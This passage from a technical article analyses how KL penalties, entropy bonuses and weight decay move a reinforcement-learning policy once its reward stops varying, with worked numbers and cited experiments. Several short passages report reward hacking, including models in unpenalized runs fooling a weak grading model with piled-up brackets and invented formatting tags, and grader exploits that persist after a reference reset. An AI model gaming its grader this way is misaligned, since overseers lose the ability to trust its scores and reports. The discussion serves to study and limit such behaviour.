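With an entropy bonus of coefficient $\tau$ and a KL penalty of coefficient $\beta$, the policy ends at the reference sampled at a temperature of $1 + \tau/\beta$. If both coefficients are 0.01, the temperature is 2 and the probability of A ends at 0.604, between the reference's 0.7 and an even split. The endpoint depends only on the ratio of the coefficients. If $\tau$ is a fifth of $\beta$, the temperature is 1.2, the value at which Liu and colleagues sampled their training answers. If $\tau$ is ten times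 $\beta$, the temperature is 11, and a language model's text would be close to noise.

For continuous actions, a KL penalty supplies the endpoint that an entropy bonus lacks. The divergence of a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ from a Gaussian reference is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2} - \frac12$$

which is smallest at the reference's own mean and spread. A robot that had learned a precise movement would lose the movement along with the precision, but its actions would not keep widening.

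### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the reweighting formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence about each answer, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, which fits a trainable distribution as closely as possible to the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, the optimum is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

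They use this reading to explain why the penalty preserves fluent and varied text. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie, and the original model's distribution has no influence on the result. The coefficient sets how much the evidence counts. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty makes the update modest.

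Under a constant reward, the evidence is equally strong for every answer, so the posterior equals the prior. The analogy is imperfect, because a person who updates on good evidence keeps the new belief after the evidence stops coming. The optimum of the penalized objective depends only on the current reward function. If a grader works correctly for a month and then passes every answer, the policy leaves the posterior it had reached and moves back to the prior.

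The Bayesian reading describes the optimum exactly but is a much weaker guide to training. Korbak and colleagues point out that it does not explain why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. It also gives little guidance on choosing the coefficient.

### The reference as passive dynamics

The same mathematics appeared earlier in control theory, in Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), which studied a system that moves between states at random if nothing controls it. A controller may change the transition probabilities directly, but its total cost includes the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged probabilities as well as a cost for being in each state. The optimal controller multiplies each uncontrolled probability by $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the total cost still to come from the next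 state, and rescales. Todorov noted that if the uncontrolled probabilities are all equal, the result is a Gibbs distribution, which is the softmax policy an entropy bonus produces.

Todorov's later paper, *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), calls the uncontrolled behavior the passive dynamics and illustrates it with a coin that is fair unless the controller biases it. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The optimal probability of heads is 0.27, because eliminating heads entirely would increase the KL penalty by more than it reduced the expected cost. If heads and tails had the same cost, the optimal probability of heads would equal the uncontrolled probability, whether that was 50% or 90%. His second example is a walk on a graph toward a goal. In a state where all available paths are equally good, the optimal action equals the passive dynamics, so the KL penalty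 is zero.

In continuous problems, Todorov's controller can shift the passive motion with a force but cannot reshape it, and the KL cost is proportional to the square of the force. The optimal force is proportional to the slope of the cost to come, so when that cost is flat, the force is zero and the system follows its passive motion.

In multi-step problems like Todorov's, a KL penalty behaves differently from an entropy bonus. Suppose the task reward is zero and the penalty counts as a negative reward at each step. The optimal value of every state is then zero, which the policy achieves by following the reference to the end of the episode. Because all states have the same optimal value, the policy ends at the reference in every state, whether the engineer puts the penalty in the reward or in the loss.

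With entropy as its reward, the earlier agent that may stop or continue for up to three decisions continued with probabilities of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50. With a KL penalty toward a reference policy that chooses each option with probability 1/2, it continues with probability 0.50 every time. The two objectives differ by $\ln n$ for each decision with $n$ options. This difference adds up over an episode, so the entropy bonus gives the agent extra reward for each further decision. An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform policy only if every episode contains the same decisions.

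A constant task reward at every step also makes a policy with a KL penalty prolong its episodes. The optimal policy gives each complete sequence of actions a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{cL/\beta}$, where $c$ is the reward per step and $L$ the number of steps. With $c$ and $\beta$ both at 1, the agent continues with probabilities of 0.83, 0.73 and 0.50 at its three decisions, and the average episode lengthens from 1.75 to 2.45 decisions. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it almost always reaches the limit. A KL penalty therefore does not return an agent to its reference policy if the agent receives a fixed maximum reward at each step and can postpone the end of the episode.

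### What the return undoes

When the total reward is constant, the return to the reference removes everything that reinforcement learning added on the training prompts, wanted or not. A model that learned to check its arithmetic or fool its grader goes back to doing so as often as before, so it may still fool its grader sometimes. The reference's own habits survive, including bad ones from earlier stages of training, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference.

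In experiments with a varying reward, the same pull limited both good and bad learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school word problems, with and without a KL penalty. When a weak language model graded the answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 37.5% true accuracy. It ended at 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. In the unpenalized runs, models fooled the judge by piling up brackets and invented formatting tags. When a program checked the answers instead, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 44.2% accuracy with the penalty and 52.1% without it. The larger model scored about the same either way.

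In these runs, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy while the reward is still driving it away. The runs do not show the policy returning to the reference after the reward stops varying. Mathematically, the policy must return, but it may not get all the way back within a training run.

A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference only on prompts in the training data and on text the policy itself generates. The policy's behavior elsewhere changes only because it uses the same weights in every situation. Many different weights can give the same probabilities on the training prompts, so a policy that matches its reference there may not have recovered its old weights, and it may still answer differently on other prompts.

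Stopping training early also limits how far a policy moves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence from the reference reaches a threshold. Under a constant reward, however, stopping leaves the policy at the threshold, while continuing to train with a penalty moves it back toward the reference.

### Fixed, previous and moving references

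Three different penalties share the name "KL penalty", and under a constant reward they have different effects. The slope of the penalty with respect to an action's logit is

$$-\beta\,\pi(a)\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

so the effect depends on how far the policy is from whatever the engineer has chosen as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose that training raised the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.99, and that B then starts to earn the same reward as A.

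| Reference in the KL penalty | Where the probability of A ends |
|---|---|
| The original model, fixed at 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The policy just before each update | 0.99 |
| A snapshot taken when the probability was 0.95, with no later reset | 0.95 |
| A running average that starts at 0.70 and closes the gap as fast as the policy does | about 0.94 |

A KL penalty toward the pre-update policy resists changes to the policy but doesn't start them. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how far one update may move the policy, measured by the divergence from the pre-update policy, and one form of PPO subtracts a penalty on that divergence. At the start of each update, the two policies are identical, so every logarithm in the penalty's slope is zero and the penalty doesn't move the policy. If the reward is constant and nothing else moves the policy, it stays at 0.99.

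A KL penalty toward the previous policy slows the drift caused by an entropy bonus but doesn't stop it. Maximizing $\tau H - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ at each update multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities by $\beta/(\beta+\tau)$, which is 0.990 for $\tau = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$. After 70 updates the logarithm has halved, the probability of A has fallen from 0.99 to 0.91, and it keeps falling toward one half. With the same coefficients, a KL penalty toward a fixed reference would lower the probability of A faster, but only to 0.698.

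Engineers can also update the reference occasionally by replacing it with a snapshot of the current policy. At the moment of this reset, the penalty exerts no pull. If the reward later becomes constant, the policy returns to the last snapshot, keeping what it learned before the reset and losing what it learned afterward. If the engineer resets again during the return, the policy stays where it is at that point. In the Bayesian reading, each reset turns the current approximation of the posterior into the next prior, which therefore includes the past evidence.

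An averaged reference follows the policy continuously, with a delay. Under a constant reward, the policy and the reference move toward each other until they meet. The table assumes that both close the gap in the log ratio at the same rate, so they meet halfway. A slower reference would pull the policy back further, and a faster one would leave the policy nearly where it was.

Resetting the reference can also preserve mistakes. If the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the grader and the engineer resets the reference before anyone notices, the exploit becomes part of the reference, and the penalty then makes it harder to train away.

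### Why engineers reset the reference

Engineers adopted resets for reasons other than protecting a policy from a constant reward. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. They found that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training proceeds, which shrinks the updates. When they extended their first run, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, scores stopped improving and the divergence from the reference jumped. They then reset the reference to a recent snapshot, and validation scores kept improving after the first reset.

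The final model beat its starting point by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. It is unclear how much of this came from resetting the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's internal state, and between stages the researchers variously added training data, changed the reward, sampled more answers per prompt and lengthened the context window. They ran no comparison that reset only the reference.

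Ackermann and colleagues tested the reference more directly by resetting it every 200 steps on a task of summarizing Reddit posts. A separate, stronger reward model scored the summaries, and the table gives the share that it rated above the human-written ones.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
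| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A reset could help merely because it weakens the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues show how much weaker it becomes. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset, round $k$ multiplies the policy from round $k-1$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{k\,r(a)/\beta}$$

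This is the optimum for the original, fixed reference with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. They therefore compared resets with weaker fixed penalties and with a schedule that kept the original reference and divided $\beta$ by the current round number. The schedule did better than a constant coefficient but did not match the resets. A run with $\beta = 0.3$ and five resets scored about the same on its training reward model as a run with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.06$, as the formula predicts, but it scored much higher with the stronger judge.

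The proposed explanation is that longer training within each round settles the model in flatter regions of the objective, where the reward model is more accurate. The supporting theory assumes Gaussian policies, which language models don't have. The advantage of resets also did not carry over to all tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a fixed reference won 52.8% of comparisons for the 3-billion-parameter model and resets won 49.2%. The two smaller models showed gaps of half a point in opposite directions.

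Using $k$ resets is equivalent to using a coefficient of $\beta/k$ only if every round has the same reward function, so the equivalence breaks down when the reward becomes constant. With different rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the exponent is their sum divided by $\beta$, and a round with a constant reward adds the same amount for every action, which cancels. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0 for five rounds with $\beta = 1$, starting from a reference of 0.7. The probability of A rises to 0.997, as it would with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.2$. If B then also earns 1, the probability of A stays at 0.997 with resets but returns to 0.7 with the fixed reference. It still returns to 0.7 if the coefficient decays, as long as the coefficient stays above zero.

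The formula also shows that the effective coefficient falls toward zero as the number of rounds with resets grows, so nothing bounds how far the policy can move from the original model. This matters to an engineer who relies on the penalty to keep a model close to a well-tested version, because the resets steadily weaken it.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for resets on other grounds. It defines a model's coverage as the expected number of samples needed to see one of its best answers. In a single-prompt problem the paper constructs, the original model needs at most six samples. Even with exact gradients, ordinary policy-gradient training can then make the best answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, because probability moves to answers that are good but not the best. The paper calls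 this coverage collapse, and recovering from it takes exponentially many steps.

A strong KL penalty toward the original model keeps the best answer from becoming rare, but it also keeps the policy far from the maximum reward. To let the policy come within $\varepsilon$ of that maximum, the coefficient has to be about as small as $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak pulls back noticeably only after the best answer has become very rare. If the reference is frequently reset to the current policy, each round can use a strong penalty, because the policy only has to improve a little before the next reset. In a simulation, an algorithm that reset the reference every 100 steps converged much faster. The theorem shows that such problems exist but does not show that they are typical, and the guarantees for resets cover only models with frozen features and a trained final layer. The theory predicts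 faster gains in the training reward, so it does not obviously explain the summarization result, in which the training reward was similar but the stronger judge's score differed.

Coverage collapse also affects when to reset the reference. Once the best answer is very rare, sampled answers may all earn the same, lower reward, leaving only the KL penalty to move the policy. A fixed reference still gives the best answer its original probability, so the penalty pulls the policy toward it, however slowly. If the reference is reset after the collapse, it gives the best answer the same tiny probability as the current policy, and the penalty no longer pulls toward that answer. Huang and colleagues avoid this by resetting often enough that coverage never collapses. Liu and colleagues reset mainly when scores had fallen or stopped improving, so their choice of snapshot for the new reference mattered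 a good deal.

### A penalty in the reward and a penalty in the loss

An engineer can subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward before the algorithm computes advantages, or keep it as a separate term in the loss. Korbak and colleagues write the combined reward as $r(x) - \beta\,\ell(x)$, where $\ell(x) = \ln(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference. When the task reward is constant, both designs take the policy to the reference, but in GRPO the strength of their pull differs sharply.

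If the penalty is part of the reward, eight correct answers no longer have equal scores, since each has its own value of $\ell$. The advantages are

$$\hat A_i = \frac{-\beta\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)}{\beta\,s_\ell + \epsilon} \approx -\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s_\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ell$ in the group. The coefficient cancels. For four correct answers with $\ell$ at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 0.0001. In a group of eight with one wrong answer, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, and a penalty with $\beta = 0.0001$ would contribute less than a thousandth of that strength. The same small coefficient is negligible on a mixed group and as strong as a task reward on a uniform one, until $\beta s_\ell$ becomes as small as the constant $\epsilon$. Ackermann and colleagues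 used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and in that variant the coefficient would keep its meaning.

With the penalty in the loss, as in the standard form of GRPO, a group with equal scores has zero advantages and still receives the KL gradient, scaled by $\beta$. How the program estimates the divergence affects what that gradient is. Liu and colleagues use, for each sample,

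$$x - \ln x - 1, \qquad x = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. If the software differentiates this expression and treats the samples as fixed, the average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies swapped. The endpoint is unchanged, but the pull is different. At 0.99 for A and a reference of 0.7, the slope on A's logit is 0.29 times $\beta$, where the divergence in its usual order gives 0.037 times $\beta$. About 99% of that pull comes from the one sample in a hundred that turns out to be B, so a small batch usually shows almost none of it.

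The simpler estimate, $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each sample, fails when the software differentiates it in this way. Its gradient is $\nabla\ln\pi$, which averages to zero over samples from the policy, for the same reason that a constant reward drops out. The KL term then does not pull the policy toward the reference on average, even though it appears in the loss and its value is logged.

A KL penalty acts directly on a group of answers with identical rewards only if the group is included in the update. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which filtered out every prompt whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. The KL term therefore never acted directly on those prompts in their runs, and the answers to them could change only through updates on other prompts, which alter the shared weights. If a broken grader passed every answer to every prompt, this filter would leave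 nothing to train on, and the policy would not change.

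## What weight decay does to a policy

Weight decay, acting alone, shrinks the weights it applies to toward zero. The policy the network computes once those weights are zero depends on its architecture and on which weights the optimizer trains.

### The decay law

Suppose that every reward is the same and the run has no entropy bonus or KL penalty. The gradient in the update is then zero, and only the shrinkage remains:

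$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,\theta_0$$

The weights halve every $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a decay coefficient of $\lambda = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$, a common choice for small networks, the half-life is about 231,000 steps. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, closer to what engineers use for reinforcement learning on language models, it is about 69 million steps. A run of 10,000 steps shrinks the weights by 3% at the higher rate and by 0.01% at the lower one.

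Learning rates usually change during a run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) defines cumulative weight decay as the product of the factors $(1-\eta_t\lambda)$ over all steps. This product is approximately $e^{-\lambda\sum\eta_t}$, so for a given $\lambda$ only the sum of the learning rates matters. A cosine schedule that falls from its peak to zero has half the sum of a constant rate held at that peak for the same number of steps.

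With a constant reward, weight decay shrinks the weights to zero if the learning rates add up to infinity. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proposes also multiplying the decay by $\eta_t/\eta_{\max}$, so that it fades faster than the learning rate. The usual theoretical conditions on a schedule require the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum, so with this rule and a constant reward the weights would stop shrinking before they reached zero.

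Decay is much stronger in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) calls $\lambda = 0.1$ a kind of default for pretraining. At the paper's peak learning rate of $4\times10^{-4}$ for the OLMo-2 model, the half-life is about 17,000 steps, and the longest run had about 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues estimate that the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's pretraining had decayed to nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, they estimate that this happened to updates from the first 10%, assuming $\lambda = 0.1$.

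The weights are a weighted sum of the pretrained weights and all past updates. After the reward stops varying, decay shrinks every term in that sum by the same factor. In a fully trainable model, it therefore shrinks the pretrained weights and the changes from reinforcement learning in equal proportion.

### What zero weights stand for

The simplest policy is a table with one logit per action in each state. Decay multiplies every logit by the same factor $s$, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of $1/s$. The example policy gives A a probability of 0.9. This falls to 0.75 after one half-life and 0.63 after two, and approaches 0.5. A linear softmax policy, which computes its logits by multiplying a matrix with a description of the state, behaves the same way. In both, the most likely action stays the most likely, so an evaluation that always takes the top action would show no change.

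In a deep network, the shrinkage compounds. If a network has $k$ layers, no biases (constants added to a layer's output) and no normalization, and its activation function is linear or ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, then multiplying all weights by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^k$. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, call such a network $k$-homogeneous. They show that once the data no longer drive it, the output $f$ of a very wide network follows

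$$\frac{df}{dt} \approx -k\lambda f$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) likewise finds that the effective regularization grows with depth. For a three-layer policy, one half-life of the weights cuts the logits to an eighth, and the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.57.

In a two-layer network whose output layer has a bias, the state-dependent part of the logits shrinks as $s^2$, while the output bias shrinks as $s$. The policy therefore loses its responses to particular states before it loses its overall preference for some actions. If the engineer exempts biases from decay, that preference never fades, and the policy ends up with the same unequal action probabilities in every state.

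### Layers followed by normalization

Most modern networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If a normalizer directly follows a layer, halving that layer's weights doesn't change the normalized output, because the normalizer scales the result back up. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows this for three kinds of normalization and concludes that decay has no regularizing effect on such weights.

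Weight decay strengthens later updates to weights whose scale doesn't affect the network's output. The same step turns a small weight vector further than a large one, and the small vector also has a larger gradient. For learning rate $\eta$ and weight vector $w$, van Laarhoven calculates an effective learning rate of $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ for plain gradient descent and $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ for Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Each time decay halves the norm, the effective rate quadruples under plain gradient descent and doubles under Adam.

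As long as the policy receives gradients, their noise makes the weights grow until the growth balances the decay. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the effective learning rate at that balance as $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. (Van Laarhoven prints $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but the formulas he combines give $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, which matches this up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.) With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, each step would change the weights by about 0.24% of their length.

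A constant reward upsets this balance if it removes the noise. In GRPO, a group with identical rewards produces no noise, so the weights of a normalized layer shrink without altering the policy. If an engineer repairs a broken grader after a long time, the first real updates will then be unusually large. An algorithm without a baseline still produces noise from a constant nonzero reward, so the weights keep their length but change direction at random. If the steps are independent, a weight vector turns by about one radian in $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps, or about 167,000 here. In this case decay affects the policy indirectly, by keeping the weights small enough for the noise to turn them.

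The last layer is the exception because no normalizer follows it. A language model gets its logits by multiplying the output of its final normalizer by an output matrix. Van Laarhoven notes that the last layer is the only one whose scale is really regularized. Decaying the output matrix flattens the logits as in the table, so the policy ends up uniform. This doesn't happen if the output matrix is exempt from decay, for example because it shares its weights with input embeddings that the optimizer doesn't decay.

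Normalizers do not fully protect transformers, the networks behind most language models, either. In a common layout, each block normalizes its input, passes it through at least two weight matrices and adds the result to a running sum that began as the token's embedding. After one half-life, the output of a feed-forward block with a ReLU activation is about a quarter of its original size for the same input. The embeddings have halved, or kept their size if they are exempt from decay, as in the OLMo models. The final normalizer cancels the overall shrinkage but not the change in proportions. The current token therefore influences the prediction more on the way to the endpoint, and what the blocks computed from the context influences it less.

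### Decay that returns the policy to its start

Many engineers fine-tune language models without changing the original weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pretrained matrix and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + BA$$

Hugging Face's widely used software sets $B$ to zero by default for ordinary layers (*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2026), so the model starts as an exact copy of the base model. Training libraries usually decay only the trainable parameters (*On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters*, 2025), so the frozen matrix doesn't change. Under a constant reward, decay shrinks $BA$ to zero and the policy returns to the base model.

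Weight decay shrinks both factors of a low-rank adapter, so the weights return toward the base model in half the time that the half-life of each factor suggests. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) shows that weight decay multiplies the product of the factors by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ per step. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the product halves in about 116,000 steps. The paper restores the ordinary rate by multiplying each factor by $\sqrt{1-\eta\lambda}$ instead. If the two factors have different learning rates, the product shrinks at a rate of $\lambda(\eta_A+\eta_B)$.

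A KL penalty often uses the base model as its reference policy, but it can return the policy to the base model's behavior on training prompts and still leave the weights changed. Weight decay on an adapter undoes the change in the weights, so it also restores the base model's answers to prompts that never appear in training. It acts even when dynamic sampling has filtered out every group with uniform rewards, provided the optimizer still takes a step. Decay returns the policy to the model the engineer attached the adapter to, which may not be the model that preceded reinforcement learning. If an engineer trains the same adapter to follow instructions and then trains it with reinforcement learning, decay removes the effects of both.

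Engineers who train all the weights can get the same endpoint by decaying toward the starting weights $\theta_{\text{start}}$ instead of zero:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\lambda\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{start}}) + \eta\,\hat g$$

L2-SP (for "starting point") decays the weights of a pretrained model toward their pretrained values during fine-tuning. L2 Init does the same for networks trained from scratch, using their initial weights, and Han and colleagues list it among the ways to keep a network able to learn new tasks. Under a constant reward, the distance to the starting weights is multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)$ at each step, so it has the same half-life as ordinary decay toward zero. A pretrained model therefore returns to its pretrained behavior, and a network trained from scratch returns to the arbitrary policy defined by its random initial weights.

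The table shows how the example policy, which starts with a 0.9 probability of choosing A, changes over one half-life of the weights (231,000 steps at the higher learning rate). The last two rows assume that the logits change in proportion to the weights.

| Network and decay | Probability of A after one half-life | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Table of logits or linear softmax | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Three layers without biases or normalization | 0.57 | 0.50 |
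| Normalized layer, output matrix exempt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Normalized layer, output matrix decayed | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Low-rank adapter on a base model at 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Decay toward starting weights that give 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

### Decay beside the loss and a penalty inside it

"Weight decay" can mean either shrinking the weights directly or adding an L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, to the loss and letting the optimizer handle its gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two are equivalent for plain gradient descent once the coefficient is rescaled by the learning rate. For optimizers like Adam, no L2 coefficient reproduces direct decay.

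An L2 penalty and weight decay act differently under Adam because Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. The L2 penalty's pull toward zero is part of the gradient, so it is divided too, and weights with large gradients shrink relatively less. AdamW, introduced by Loshchilov and Hutter, applies the shrinkage outside the division. Every decayed weight then loses the same fraction per step whatever its gradients, so the half-life formula applies. The formula doesn't apply to Adam with an L2 penalty. Under a constant reward, the penalty's gradient may be the only one left, and Adam enlarges it.

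Calculating a half-life from a published weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ requires knowing which formula the software used. In Loshchilov and Hutter's formula, the fraction of the weights lost per step is $\lambda$ times a schedule multiplier, without the base learning rate. With a multiplier of 1, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 would halve the weights in 69 steps. The software library PyTorch instead multiplies $\lambda$ by the learning rate, as do Bordt and Han.

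### When something still pushes back

Decay reaches its endpoint only if no gradient opposes it. Apte gives a one-dimensional example in which the loss is $\frac{a}{2}(w-c)^2$, so that training alone would bring the weight $w$ to $c$. With decay, it settles at

$$\bar w = \frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,c$$

If $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight with $a = 1$ keeps 99% of its value and one with $a = 0.01$ keeps half. If $a = 0$, as under a constant reward, the weight goes to zero for any positive $\lambda$.

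On a solved task, the reward supplies this resistance. Suppose the policy is a table of two logits, one for action A, which earns 1, and one for action B, which earns 0. With plain gradient updates and $\lambda = 0.01$, the reward's push and the decay balance when A has a probability of 0.98. If B then also earns 1, the reward no longer opposes the decay, and the policy drifts to an even split.

A KL penalty can also resist weight decay, but only partly. Suppose the reward is constant, the reference gives A a probability of 0.7, and both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are 0.01. The policy then ends with a probability of 0.57 for A, closer to an even split than to the reference. The balance would be different in a large network, where many weights contribute to each logit, but the policy still ends exactly at a fixed reference only when nothing decays the weights toward a different policy.

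### Which behaviors fade first

If the reward is constant and every logit shrinks by the same factor, weak preferences approach an even split sooner than strong ones. In a two-way choice, halving the logits moves a probability of 0.6 to 0.55 and a probability of 0.999 to 0.97. Long chains of confident choices are still fragile. A policy that makes 1,000 choices in a row, each correct with a probability of 0.999, gets all of them right 37% of the time, but only 14% of the time after the logits shrink by 10%. A language model could therefore lose the ability to complete a long proof while its answers to short questions still looked almost the same.

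On a solved task, the strength of the remaining error signal also affects how quickly, and in what order, weight decay erases what a network has learned. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari split what a very wide network learns into separate patterns, or modes, each with its own learning speed $\gamma$. According to their equation for a two-layer network with $\lambda = 0.01$ and squared-error loss, a mode with $\gamma = 1$ takes about 220 units of $1/\eta$ steps to fall to half its target value, and a mode with $\gamma = 0.1$ takes about 105. Without an error signal, every mode halves in 35 units, whatever its $\gamma$.

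Their theory describes supervised learning in infinitely wide networks, where the output eventually falls to zero even though the loss is still active. The output did not decay to zero in their finite networks. The predicted time scale matched the experiments more closely, with the number of steps to peak accuracy roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$ across image classifiers of several designs.

The closest measurement for language models comes from Bordt and colleagues, who inserted questions from seven standard benchmarks into the pretraining data of a 124-million-parameter model, repeating some up to 144 times. They continued training on clean text with four weight decay coefficients and tracked how much better the model did on the inserted questions than on unseen ones. Stronger decay made this advantage disappear sooner. Their plots cover 62,500 steps for a coefficient of 0.1 and 120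 steps for the strongest setting. At every setting, the model forgot faster than the cumulative decay alone would predict.

New data probably account for much of the difference. The model also forgot without weight decay, and when it trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, forgetting leveled off before it was complete. The model remembered questions better when they were spread evenly through training than when they were bunched near the end. In a separate test on OLMo-7B, four exposures to each question raised accuracy by 17 points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain.

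These experiments resemble a run in which the reward for one skill has stopped varying while training on other prompts continues. They are weaker evidence about a run in which every reward is constant, because then no new data change the weights and only the slower cumulative decay remains. Bordt and colleagues also tested only exact copies of benchmark questions, and warn that models may forget other material differently.

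For adapters, changing the decay coefficient may make no visible difference over a short run. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) varied the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1 while fine-tuning language models, then measured how well the training texts could be identified. The score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect detection) differed by less than 0.010 from its value without decay. Decay can still affect the shape of what an adapter learns. In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025), GPT-2 learned a small collection of Shakespeare with a low-rank adapter, and stronger decay concentrated the learned change in fewer directions. This concentration also requires a gradient, because under a constant reward decay shrinks all directions of $BA$ by the same factor.

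### Decay before reinforcement learning

Weight decay during pretraining may affect how easily later training changes a model. Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different decay coefficients, then fine-tuned them on example answers for twelve tasks, including mathematics, medicine and safety. Models pretrained with a coefficient above the default of 0.1 usually did better after fine-tuning. The best coefficient for the reasoning tasks was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter.

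Some of these models had been worse at predicting text before fine-tuning. The OLMo-2 model with longer pretraining had a validation loss of 2.609 with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and 2.706 with 1.0 (lower is better), yet the version trained with 1.0 did better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The researchers varied only the weight decay, so it caused the improvement in the settings they tested. Their explanations, such as lower-rank attention matrices and less overfitting to the pretraining data, are based on correlations.

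Han and colleagues' finding concerns how well a model learns from an informative signal, and they didn't test reinforcement learning. Decay during pretraining acts alongside billions of tokens of text, whereas decay during a run with constant reward acts alone, so the benefit they found gives no reason to expect that decay would improve a policy whose reward has stopped varying. If their result carries over to reinforcement learning, a model pretrained with more decay might respond more readily to a reward, and to an entropy bonus or KL penalty that keeps acting after the reward stops varying. They also found that models that adapted better to new tasks sometimes lost more of their earlier benchmark performance.

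## How fast the drift goes

With a constant reward, an entropy bonus leads to equal probabilities whatever its coefficient, but the time this takes can differ by a factor of more than a million between update rules. Two actions are enough to show why. Let $g = z_A - z_B$ be the gap between their logits, so that A has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. The probability rises with the gap at a rate of $p(1-p)$, and the entropy changes with the probability at a rate of $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $-g$. The slope of the entropy with respect to the gap is therefore $-g\,p(1-p)$. The plain gradient lowers A's logit by this slope times $\tau$ and raises B's logit by the same amount, so the gap closes twice as fast:

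$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -2\tau\, g\, p(1-p)$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The times below come from solving equations like this one, not from published measurements.
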